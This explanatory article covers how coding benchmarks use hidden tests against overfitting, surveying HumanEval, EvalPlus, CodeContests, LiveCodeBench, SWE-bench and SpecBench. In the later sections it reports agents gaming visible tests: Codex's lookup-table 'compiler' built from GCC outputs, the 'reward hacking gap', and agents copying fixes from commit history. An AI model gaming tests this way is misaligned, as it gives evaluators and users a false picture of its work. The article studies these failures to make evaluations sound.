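# Hidden tests in coding benchmarks: how withheld confirmation sets guard against overfitting to public tests

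## How tests grade code, and why some are kept hidden

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that measures how well a computer system writes software. The systems are mostly large language models, which generate code from a written request, and agents, which are language models run inside a harness, software that lets them edit files, run commands and try again. Each problem, or task, has a description of what the program must do and a set of tests that check whether a submitted program does it. Because no human reads the code, benchmarks are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare, but the accuracy of a score depends entirely on the tests.

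Earlier evaluations mostly scored how closely a model's output resembled a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues argued for running the code instead, because many different programs can do the same job. They also found that wrong programs from Codex, the OpenAI model they studied, often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. With the paper, they released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

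### From one test case to a score

A test case pairs an input or situation with the behaviour a correct program must show. The harness runs the submitted program on the input in a sandbox (an isolated environment, since generated code can do damage) and compares the result with the expected one. Crashing or exceeding the time limit usually counts as a failure.

"Pass rate" can mean the share of test cases that a program passes, or the share of tasks on which a program passes every test case. A program that passes nine of a task's ten test cases has a pass rate of 90% in the first sense but counts as failing the task in the second. Chen and colleagues use the stricter count, as does SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench task has some tests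 that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards, and others that pass both before and after, to check that the fix breaks nothing else. The model doesn't see any of these tests, and its change must pass all of them.

Language models give different answers to the same request, so a single attempt per task is a noisy measurement. The usual remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes all its tests, averaged over the tasks. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* programs per task, where *n* is at least *k*, counting the number *c* that pass, and computing

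$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* all fail. Suppose one of four programs passes and *k* = 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − ¼)² gives 0.44, but it is biased. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the ordinary pass rate.

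Pass@k overstates a model's ability when *k* is large, because it assumes that someone can use the tests to pick a correct attempt out of the *k*. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts and the tests to choose among them. When the researchers instead submitted the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

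### A leap-year function

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that are not divisible by 400. The task description includes this rule, and everything in the description about how the program must behave is called the specification. The solver can also see four test cases, for 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2004.

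Two wrong programs pass all four visible tests. One returns "leap" whenever the year is divisible by 4. The other looks up the year in a table with four entries, one per test, and returns "not leap" for any other year.

| Year | Correct answer | "Divisible by 4" | Four-entry table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 (visible) | not leap | not leap | not leap |
| 2000 (visible) | leap | leap | leap |
| 2001 (visible) | not leap | not leap | not leap |
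| 2004 (visible) | leap | leap | leap |
| 1900 (hidden) | not leap | leap (wrong) | not leap |
| 2024 (hidden) | leap | leap | not leap (wrong) |

A hidden test for 1900 exposes the first program but not the table, which gets 1900 right by accident. To expose the table, the grader needs a leap year that was not among the visible tests, and any such year will work. A hidden test for 2023 would not expose either one.

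The visible tests are also a poor way to rank wrong programs. A third attempt, "divisible by 4 but not by 100", errs on one year in every 400, while "divisible by 4" errs on three. Yet the better program fails the visible test for 2000, and the worse one passes it.

The spreadsheets Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel both treat 1900 as a leap year. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Lotus 1-2-3 did this because it simplified date handling, and Excel adopted the error to stay compatible. Excel handles 2100 correctly, so a hidden test for 2100 would catch the "divisible by 4" program but not Excel's bug.

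### Tests as samples

The leap-year tests don't settle the matter because they check only a sample of the cases the specification covers. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrates the general point with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concludes that anyone who treats the multiplier as a black box can only do "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes of critical cases. From this he draws his much-quoted corollary that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

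The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can prove a function correct if it has a finite set of inputs and you try them all. A leap-year function restricted to the years 1583 to 9999 needs 8,417 calls, which a computer can run almost instantly. But most benchmark tasks take lists, texts or whole code repositories as input, and a test author can write down only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

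The choice of hidden tests matters a great deal. If the hidden tests for the leap-year task were years drawn at random, each would have a 3-in-400 chance of exposing the "divisible by 4" program, and the grader would need about 400 of them to catch it with 95% probability. A single test of the year 1900 would catch it. Adding many more tests also helps when the original suite is thin. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extension of HumanEval that has 80 times as many tests and corrects some faulty reference solutions. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and almost every model's score fell, by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and up to 28.9% at pass@100.

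Tests can also reject correct programs. The 1900 test is fair only because the specification states the century exception. *Relic* (2026) states the general principle that a benchmark may hide the instances it tests but should not hide the requirements. Benchmarks break this principle fairly often. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed selection of SWE-bench, choosing ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve. It found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so many valid fixes fail before the tests start.

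### Public tier, hidden tier, holdout

The four visible years form the public tier of the leap-year task. A test belongs to this tier if someone can see its content or its verdict while the solution is still in development. If a solver cannot read the test for 1900 but can submit a program, learn that it failed that test, and submit another, then the 1900 test is public too. The hidden tier consists of the tests that the benchmark's operators withhold during development and use only for evaluation.

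Holdout is the wider term, from statistics and machine learning, for any data that researchers set aside and do not use to choose anything under evaluation. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls it a promise about unavailable information, rather than a folder or a column in a data file. Under this promise, the program, thresholds, exclusions and hypothesis must all be chosen without using the withheld data.

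The holdout guards against overfitting. A program overfits when it has adapted to particular tests and does worse on other tests of the same specification. The four-entry table is the pure case, since it contains nothing except the visible tests. The "divisible by 4" program is a milder and probably more common case. It captures a real regularity, but its author stopped looking because the visible tests passed. Nobody can tell either program from a correct one by the public score alone.

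İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, a study of whether small models can repair their own failed programs, writes the distinction between the tiers as a pair of definitions. Let $\mathcal{O}(c,T)=1$ if program *c* passes every test in tier *T*, and let a model make *R* attempts, $c_1,\dots,c_R$. Then

$$U_p = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists r \le R:\ \mathcal{O}(c_r,T_p)=1\right],$$

$$U = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists r \le R:\ \mathcal{O}(c_r,T_p)=1 \land \mathcal{O}(c_r,T_h)=1\right],$$

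where $T_p$ is the public tier and $T_h$ the hidden one. The first quantity records that some attempt passed the public tests. The second, which İşcan calls a true unlock, requires a single attempt to pass both tiers. If a model's attempts at the leap-year task are the "divisible by 4" program and the four-entry table, then $U_p = 1$. With 1900 and 2024 in the hidden tier, $U = 0$.

Public test results are useful for screening, which means deciding what deserves further testing. Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex on APPS, a collection of competition-style problems whose descriptions include three worked examples. They generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed the three examples. On the introductory problems, a single program from the filtered set solved 22.78%, against 4.14% for a single unfiltered program, as measured by the benchmark's own test suite. The three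 examples were very effective for screening, even though passing them was poor proof that a program was correct.

Confirmation tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed in advance, using evidence that played no part in choosing it. For the leap-year function, the developer settles on one program, records the claim that it follows the Gregorian rule, and only then runs it on the hidden years. If it fails on 1900 and she adds a line that treats 1900 as a special case, the program will pass the hidden test but still get 2100 wrong. The year 1900 has become a public test for the repaired program, so she needs a year she has not yet used to confirm the repair. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a method for building agents from behavioural specifications, makes this conversion explicit. Its benchmark mode uses the hidden tests, 30 to 60% of the total, only for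 reporting. In its production mode, a hidden test that fails becomes visible, and the method rebuilds the agent with that test in view. This is sensible engineering, but the test can no longer serve as independent confirmation for the rebuilt agent.

### Fitting a task and fitting a benchmark

The overfitting discussed so far occurs in individual programs, and adding more test cases for the same task remedies it. Developers can also tune a whole system to a benchmark, and adding test cases for the same tasks does not fix that.

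Suppose a team is improving a coding agent on a benchmark that includes the leap-year task. The team notices the failure on 1900 and adds an instruction to the agent's prompt to check century years in calendar problems. The agent now writes a fully correct leap-year function, which will pass a hidden test on any year. But if the team works through the whole benchmark this way, the agent's overall score will overstate how well it does on tasks the team has never looked at. To detect that, the evaluator has to hold out whole tasks, such as week numbering or currency conversion.

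Held-out tasks do not replace hidden test cases either. An agent that sees the tests for each new task can write a lookup table for each one and score perfectly on tasks it has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for a C compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The benchmark gives every task a visible and a held-out test suite. The paper distinguishes this design from that of benchmarks like SWE-bench Pro, which divide the tasks themselves between splits.

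What to withhold therefore depends on the claim. Showing that a program meets its specification requires unseen test cases, while showing that an agent is good at programming requires unseen tasks that also have unseen test cases. Meiklejohn met the same problem in a project on recognising songs from concert recordings. When the data is split by track, songs from the same show end up in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that seems to recognise a song may partly be recognising the show it came from.

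### The condition on a hidden score

A score on hidden tests is informative only as long as nobody has used it to choose or change the program. If a program was finished before anyone consulted the hidden tests, its result on them is a fair estimate of its result on other tests of the same kind. If a developer instead tried variants until one passed the hidden tests, any program that happened to fit those tests would have earned the same score. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, states that in machine learning generally, a holdout score is accurate when the model is independent of the holdout data, and that a team ends this independence when it modifies its model in response to an earlier holdout score. This can happen even if no one on the team has seen the data, because the score itself contains information about the data.

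Data loses its value as confirmation only for claims it helped shape. As Meiklejohn argues, a recording used to tune one recogniser cannot confirm that recogniser or later versions derived from it, but it can still help answer an unrelated question.

The argument from independence does not show how much damage reusing a test set does. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams repeatedly submit predictive models and see their scores on a fixed holdout. The final ranking came from a second test set that the organisers used only once. Substantial overfitting to the holdout should have made the two rankings diverge, but the researchers found little evidence of it. So a reused holdout can stay accurate for longer than the loss of its guarantee would suggest. However, the Kaggle entrants received only scores, while the agent with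 the C compiler had the visible test programs and could run them through an existing compiler to collect the answers.

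## What is hidden, and from whom

Coding benchmarks differ widely in how much they reveal, so the word "hidden" means little unless readers know what a benchmark's authors withheld and from whom.

Benchmark authors can withhold extra test cases for a known task, whole tasks, or whole repositories (a software project's files and their change history). They can keep this material from the model while it works, out of the model's training data, from developers who use the benchmark to build systems, or from everyone except the benchmark's keeper. A test hidden in one of these ways may still be exposed in another. For example, a contest problem published yesterday is not in any existing model's training data, but a developer can read it today and tune an agent to it.

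### HumanEval and EvalPlus

A HumanEval prompt contains a function's name and arguments and a short description of what the function must do, sometimes with worked examples. The model writes the body of the function, and the harness runs it on tests that are not in the prompt. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing problems. More than ten repositories, for example, contained answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The researchers then released the whole dataset, including the tests, on GitHub.

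*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduces EvalPlus, a framework that adds test cases to these same tasks. EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and a few existing inputs to generate difficult new ones. A program then alters these inputs according to their type, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Conditions written for each task, such as "n must be positive", filter out invalid inputs. Finally, the harness runs the reference solution and the model's program on every remaining input and compares the outputs.

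The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, ranging from 12 for one task to 1,100 for others. By the same count, the original HumanEval averages 9.6, slightly more than Chen and colleagues' own figure. One of the new tests exposes an error that all the original tests missed, in a ChatGPT program that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorts the elements correctly but then converts the result to a set, which does not preserve the order.

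Running so many tests is slow, so a reduced version uses an average of 16.1 tests per task. One way to choose them is to keep the tests that catch wrong programs written by models other than the one being evaluated, so that its own failures don't affect the selection.

HumanEval is now mainly useful for small models. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of the benchmark's contest problems when it only had to write the code. HumanEval's short functions are mostly easier than these problems, so they can now hardly separate the strongest models.

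### Prompt-hidden and secret

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tests models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and calls the EvalPlus tests "prompt-hidden", meaning the prompt does not show them. The models try to repair programs that failed the public tests. Some are given the failed code, some are given facts from its execution, and some start again. A repair counts only if it also passes the prompt-hidden tests.

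Prompt-hidden tests are good enough for this experiment. The models are frozen, meaning they aren't retrained during the study, and their only input is the prompt. A repair that fits only the public tests will fail if the additional tests check the behavior it gets wrong. If a model's training data included the EvalPlus tests, that exposure is the same for every kind of prompt, so comparing prompts is still fairly safe.

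Comparisons between models are less safe because the EvalPlus team put its tools, its enlarged datasets and all the model-written programs online. A newer model may have trained on tests that were not available to an older one. A developer can also run an agent on the tests, read the failures and rewrite the agent's instructions. An agent with web access could fetch the tests during the task, in which case they would not be prompt-hidden. "Prompt-hidden" describes only what one model saw in one run. A secret test must also be kept from the model's developers and out of its training data, so whoever holds it must never publish it.

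### Contest problems and dates

Programming contests have long hidden their tests from human contestants. A contestant reads a problem description with one or more examples and submits a program, which the server runs on the hidden tests. The contestant learns whether the program passed, though not necessarily why it failed, and loses points for wrong submissions.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, turned this arrangement into a dataset called CodeContests. Its 165 evaluation problems come from Codeforces, and each has three groups of tests:

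- An average of 1.7 example tests appear in the problem description, so the model sees them.
- An average of 9.4 hidden tests come from the results pages that Codeforces opens once a contest is over.
- An average of 192.7 generated tests come from small random changes to the existing inputs. The researchers kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output for it.

The researchers needed the generated tests because Codeforces displays only part of any test longer than about 400 characters, so they could not recover the complete set. They checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems. With only the recovered tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. After the researchers added the generated tests and dropped problems whose tests were still inadequate, 4% were wrong. Many correct but slow programs were still accepted, and 46% of all accepted programs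 were either wrong or too slow.

AlphaCode, the system the dataset was built for, could use the example tests freely but not the others. It generated a very large number of programs per problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples, grouped the rest by behaviour, and submitted at most ten. Li and colleagues write the score as *n*@*k*, the percentage of problems solved with *n* submissions chosen from *k* programs. Pass@*k* is the special case *k*@*k*, in which every program is submitted and run on the hidden tests. With ten submissions per problem, the best result was 29.6% on the evaluation problems and 34.2% on a separate set of 117 validation problems.

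The researchers also used dates to keep the evaluation problems out of the training data. Everything AlphaCode trained on had appeared by 14 July 2021, and the evaluation problems appeared after 21 September. This worked for AlphaCode, but the CodeContests problems and all three groups of tests are now public, so the training data of models that use web pages collected since then may include them.

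Sources disagree on whether Codeforces tests are secret. Xie and colleagues write that neither Codeforces nor LeetCode, another contest site, publicly releases its hidden tests, but Li and colleagues describe collecting Codeforces tests from the site's results pages. Both accounts can be true if "releases" means publishing the complete files, since the results pages cut off longer tests. LeetCode does seem to keep its tests secret. Even so, anyone can repeatedly submit programs to LeetCode and see the verdicts, which puts its tests in the public tier for those programs.

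In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed dividing date with a moving one. They collect new problems from LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder and label each with its contest date. Evaluators score a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer does not give a cutoff. As in a contest, the model sees the description and the examples, and hidden tests grade its program. AtCoder supplies the hidden tests for its own problems. For LeetCode problems, GPT-4-Turbo writes small programs that generate valid inputs, and the researchers add some inputs on which LeetCode's own grader had rejected a program. The first 511 problems had an average of 17 tests each.

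Release dates can also expose contamination. On LeetCode problems, one DeepSeek model's score fell sharply for problems released from September 2023, the month the model came out. GPT-4o's score fell for problems released from November 2023, just after its training data ended. If the problems had become harder, both scores should have fallen in the same month.

LiveCodeBench deliberately reveals some hidden tests in its self-repair exercise. The model sees a test case that its first program failed before it writes a second one.

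A benchmark of this kind also becomes outdated unless someone keeps adding problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A model whose training data runs past April 2025 may have seen any of them. The hidden test cases still check the model's programs, but the problems' dates no longer protect against memorisation.

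### SWE-bench

Contest problems are short and self-contained, but Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the new tests on the old code, then applied the rest of the change and ran the tests again. A task needed at least one test that went from failing to passing. After they removed tasks that would not install or run, 2,294 were left.

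The model receives the issue text and the complete code from before the fix. Grading uses an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests per task for the issue itself and a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests for everything else.

OpenAI's statement that the model does not see the tests is clearly true of the fail-to-pass tests, which the harness adds only for grading. The pass-to-pass tests are less well hidden. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)*, which describes a later benchmark with the same two groups, calls them pre-existing tests. An agent with the complete repository can generally read and run tests already in it, so only the fail-to-pass tests are reliably hidden while the agent works.

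SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests are left out of the prompt but are otherwise public, because they come from accepted pull requests on GitHub, which also contain the fixes that pass them. Jimenez and colleagues expected to deal with this by continually adding issues more recent than a model's training data, as LiveCodeBench does with contest problems. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lists two later benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that automate the collection. But SWE-bench itself and its Verified subset stayed fixed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because the models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Others still use it. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a software repair system, reports results on the 500 Verified tasks and calls SWE-bench's tests a "hidden test suite", which is accurate only in that the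 prompt omits them.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, split into three sets that share no repositories:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects | Tasks and results are public |
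| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private and publishes no leaderboard results |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Start-up companies | Scale AI keeps the tasks private but publishes results |

Each task again has fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets more information than in SWE-bench. Besides a rewritten problem statement, it receives a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, the names of the classes and functions the tests expect. This should prevent valid fixes from being rejected over a name the description never mentioned. No repository contributes more than 100 tasks, which limits how much an agent can gain by being good at one project.

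The split is by repository because tasks from the same project share a layout and conventions. An agent tuned on fifty issues from one project has learned these, which helps it with the fifty-first even if that issue is unseen. Meiklejohn had a similar problem with songs from the same concert. Jimenez and colleagues had already separated repositories in SWE-bench, whose 19,000 training examples come from 37 projects outside the benchmark.

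The held-out and commercial sets are private in different ways. For the held-out set, Scale AI withholds its choice of projects and changes, along with the rewritten descriptions, so a developer cannot tune an agent to these tasks. But the projects are open source, so their code and original tests may already be on the web, and a model may have trained on the code. Copyleft licences are the only safeguard against this. Both open-source sets use projects under licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect companies to avoid such code in training. The commercial set gives stronger protection because its code was never public.

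Even this protection weakens when the model runs on its developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the evaluator has to send the test material to the developer, who may record it. With a coding agent, this material includes the task description and whatever code the agent reads. The fail-to-pass tests don't have to leave the evaluator's machines, because they run after the agent has finished.

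SWE-bench Pro is widely used, and OpenAI recommended its public set in February 2026, when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Which fitting each design can reveal

| Benchmark | What the solver sees | What grades the program | Who can read the grading tests | What fitting it can reveal |
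|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Function header and description, sometimes with examples | About 8 tests per task | Anyone | Programs fitted to the examples, if the few tests happen to catch them |
| HumanEval+ | The same | About 764 tests per task | Anyone | Programs fitted to the examples or to the original tests |
| CodeContests | Description and about 2 examples | About 200 hidden and generated tests | Anyone | Programs fitted to the examples |
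| LiveCodeBench | Description and examples | About 17 tests per task | Anyone, once the problem is in a release | Programs fitted to the examples; memorised tasks, if some are newer than the training data |
| SWE-bench | Issue text and repository | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | Anyone | Changes that satisfy the existing tests but do not resolve the issue |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | Description, requirements and repository | The same two groups | Anyone | The same as SWE-bench |
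| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | The same | The same two groups | Scale AI, though the original projects are public | Also systems tuned to the public tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | The same | The same two groups | Scale AI and the companies that supplied the code | Also tuned systems and memorised code |

HumanEval+ has by far the most tests per task in the table, but it cannot detect a system tuned to HumanEval's 164 tasks. If tuning makes the system's programs correct, they also pass the added tests.

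Adding tests to HumanEval's tasks made some fine-tuned open models look better, while new tasks made such models as a group look worse. Two open models fine-tuned for code, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+, which has the added tests. When Jain and colleagues compared HumanEval scores with scores on LiveCodeBench's new tasks, they found a group of models that did well only on HumanEval, mostly fine-tuned open models. Overfitting to HumanEval is a likely explanation but not the only one, because the two studies covered different sets of models and LiveCodeBench's problems are also of a different kind.

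Hidden tasks have the opposite weakness if the agent can read the tests or the answers while it works. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, mentions that the model's developers changed the official SWE-bench Pro environment to stop agents from finding the correct fix in the project's commit history. An agent that copies fixes from the history can do so in any repository where the history contains them, even one that nobody has tuned it on. If the held-out environments had the same flaw, the agent would score well on both the public and the held-out set, and neither score would show that it could not solve the tasks itself.

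Deng and colleagues built the held-out set of SWE-bench Pro to mirror the public set, so it comes closest to a fair check on tuning, as long as the agent cannot reach the answers. However, Scale AI does not plan to put the held-out results on the public leaderboards, so outsiders have to rely on the commercial set. At launch, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones. The commercial code comes from a different kind of project, so its tasks may be harder, and the drop alone cannot show how much of the public score came from tuning or memory.

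## How a program comes to fit the tests it can see

An agent may score lower on a benchmark's private tasks than on its public ones just because the private tasks are harder. Running one program on two sets of tests for the same task makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. If the program passes the tests that guided its development but fails others that follow from the same specification, it has an error that the visible tests missed. Software engineers were making this comparison years before language models could write useful code.

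### Automated program repair

An automated repair tool takes a program with a bug and a set of test cases, at least one of which the program fails, and searches for an edit that makes it pass them all. GenProg, a well-known tool of this kind, first finds the parts of the program that run during the failing tests, since the bug is probably there. It then makes many random variants by deleting code at those places or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. Variants that pass more tests have a better chance of surviving into the next round, where GenProg combines and mutates them. GenProg has no specification of what the program should do other than the tests, and it stops when a variant passes all of them or time runs out.

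Researchers mostly judged such repairs with the same tests that had guided the search. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used separate tests. They collected 998 buggy programs students had submitted for six small exercises in an introductory C course. Each exercise had two test suites. The instructor wrote one, with six to nine tests, from the assignment's description. The other came mostly from KLEE, a tool that analyses a reference solution and generates inputs to cover every branch of its code.

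GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits, used the instructor's tests to look for patches. Each found at least one patch for nearly 60% of the programs it attempted. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests, which the tools had never used. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was at least as likely to break something as to fix something.

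One student's function for the median of three numbers shows how this happens. It returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in (2, 0, 1). GenProg tried to repair it using the six generated tests, only one of which, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first. One of its patches removed a correct condition and added a rule that returns the third number in nearly every case where the second is smaller than the first. The patched function passed all six tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than the original. It now got (8, 2, 6) right, but it returned 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), where the median is 6 both times.

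The quality of the tests used to build a patch made a large difference. Patches built from the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built from the generated tests did on the instructor's. Patches built from more of the instructor's tests also did better than those built from a few. Trimming each patch to its smallest working form had no measurable effect on overfitting, and letting several patches for the same bug vote on the answer rarely helped.

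The students' own repairs were not significantly better than the tools'. An automatic grader had told them how many of the instructor's tests each submission passed, without revealing the tests, and they could resubmit as often as they liked. Many of their final programs still failed some of the generated tests. This doesn't prove that the grader's feedback caused the errors, since beginners also overlook cases when they have no feedback.

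Later studies of repair tools found the same problem. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73 to 81% of patches for C programs overfitted, and another in which the rate for three repair techniques was 92 to 98%. These figures count patches with any detected error, so they are higher than the share of tests that a typical patch fails. A team including Lo and Le Goues also found overfitting in semantics-based repair, which replaces random search with logic. The tool derives logical constraints on the missing code and constructs a patch that satisfies them, but the patch can still overfit if the constraints come from the same few tests.

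### Tests too weak to catch an error

A program can also pass its tests by luck, if it contains an error that none of them triggers. Li and colleagues call a wrong program that passes every test a false positive, and they estimated how common these were in three datasets while building AlphaCode. Besides checking CodeContests, they read 50 accepted programs from HumanEval and 50 from APPS, all written by one of their smaller models. They found that 30% of the HumanEval programs and 60% of the APPS programs were wrong, compared with 62% for CodeContests before they improved its tests. With only 50 programs in each sample, the larger percentages could be off by about 13 points either way.

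APPS had about 21 tests per problem and HumanEval fewer than eight, yet APPS had twice the rate of false positives. Its problems are more complex, so there are more ways to be wrong. The model also generated 10,000 programs per APPS problem and only 200 per HumanEval problem, and each extra program is another chance to pass by accident. Even when the average number of tests is high, some problems can have hardly any tests, or many that check much the same thing. For this reason, Li and colleagues kept an evaluation problem only if it had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different correct outputs, since a program that always prints "YES" might otherwise pass.

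The EvalPlus results on HumanEval are also consistent with extra attempts producing more lucky passes. The largest drop in scores was 28.9% with a hundred attempts per task, well above the largest drop with a single attempt. It is close to the 30% that Li and colleagues found by hand with 200 attempts, although the two teams studied different models. Generated tests have since become common in coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench.

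### SpecBench

The programs in these studies are short, and most of their errors are missed cases. *SpecBench*, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, covers much larger programs and distinguishes several ways of passing the visible tests without meeting the specification. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete system in Python, C or Go. The smallest system is a parser for JSON, a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

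The agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and a visible test suite that it can run any number of times. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check four parts of the query language SQL separately: SELECT picks columns, JOIN links tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. A hidden test may use all four in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference solution passes both suites. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

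For a program *c*, the public-hidden gap is the difference between its two pass rates:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c),$$

where $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests passed and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden tests passed. Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap", a name that suggests cheating, though the number alone cannot show what an agent intended.

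The researchers ran three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they tested with several models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and chose which version to continue from. Over about 2,000 runs, the models reached nearly the same very high visible scores, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under each of three search strategies. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have larger gaps.

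### A table instead of a compiler

In the most extreme case, the C compiler Codex wrote was a lookup table. Codex ran each visible test program through GCC, a real compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the output under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's text. Given a C program, the "compiler" computes the hash, looks up the output and emits code that prints it.

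Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program, AIDE, selects versions by their visible score, so it chose the table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. A developer with both versions but only the visible scores would probably have done the same. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates scores even when none is an exploit, but here it also discarded working code.

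Hardcoding of this kind was rare. Zhao and colleagues inspected generated programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs whose features fail when combined, programs that miss edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Many more programs failed on combined features or edge cases than deliberately exploited the tests.

### Features that work only separately

One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It has a separate piece of code for each SQL command, and each piece works, but the pieces share no record of which columns exist at each stage of a query. So when a query joins a table of employees to a table of departments and then groups the result by department, the GROUP BY code cannot find the columns the join added.

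Nothing in this program refers to a particular test, and a reviewer who read the code for any single feature might well approve it. The agent built what the visible tests checked but did not design the parts to work together. Weaker models produced more programs of this kind than stronger ones. The 35% figure is rough because the database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine percentage points.

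Scores can drop even more when the product is an agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes an evaluation in which coding agents build other agents to a written requirement. The agents built in runs that finished development with a score of 90 or above averaged 9.9 on held-out cases. These scores don't show whether the cause was hardcoding, missing cases or parts that failed together.

### Larger programs, larger gaps

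In SpecBench, the worst gaps grow with task size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and does not mention the percentile.) The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

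Their explanation is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. Ten features can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, while a suite that tests each feature separately grows only in proportion to the number of features. SpecBench's visible suites grow even less, from an average of 53 tests for short tasks to 54 for long ones, although the long programs are about nine times as large. Long programs therefore have far fewer visible tests per line, which may account for some of the trend.

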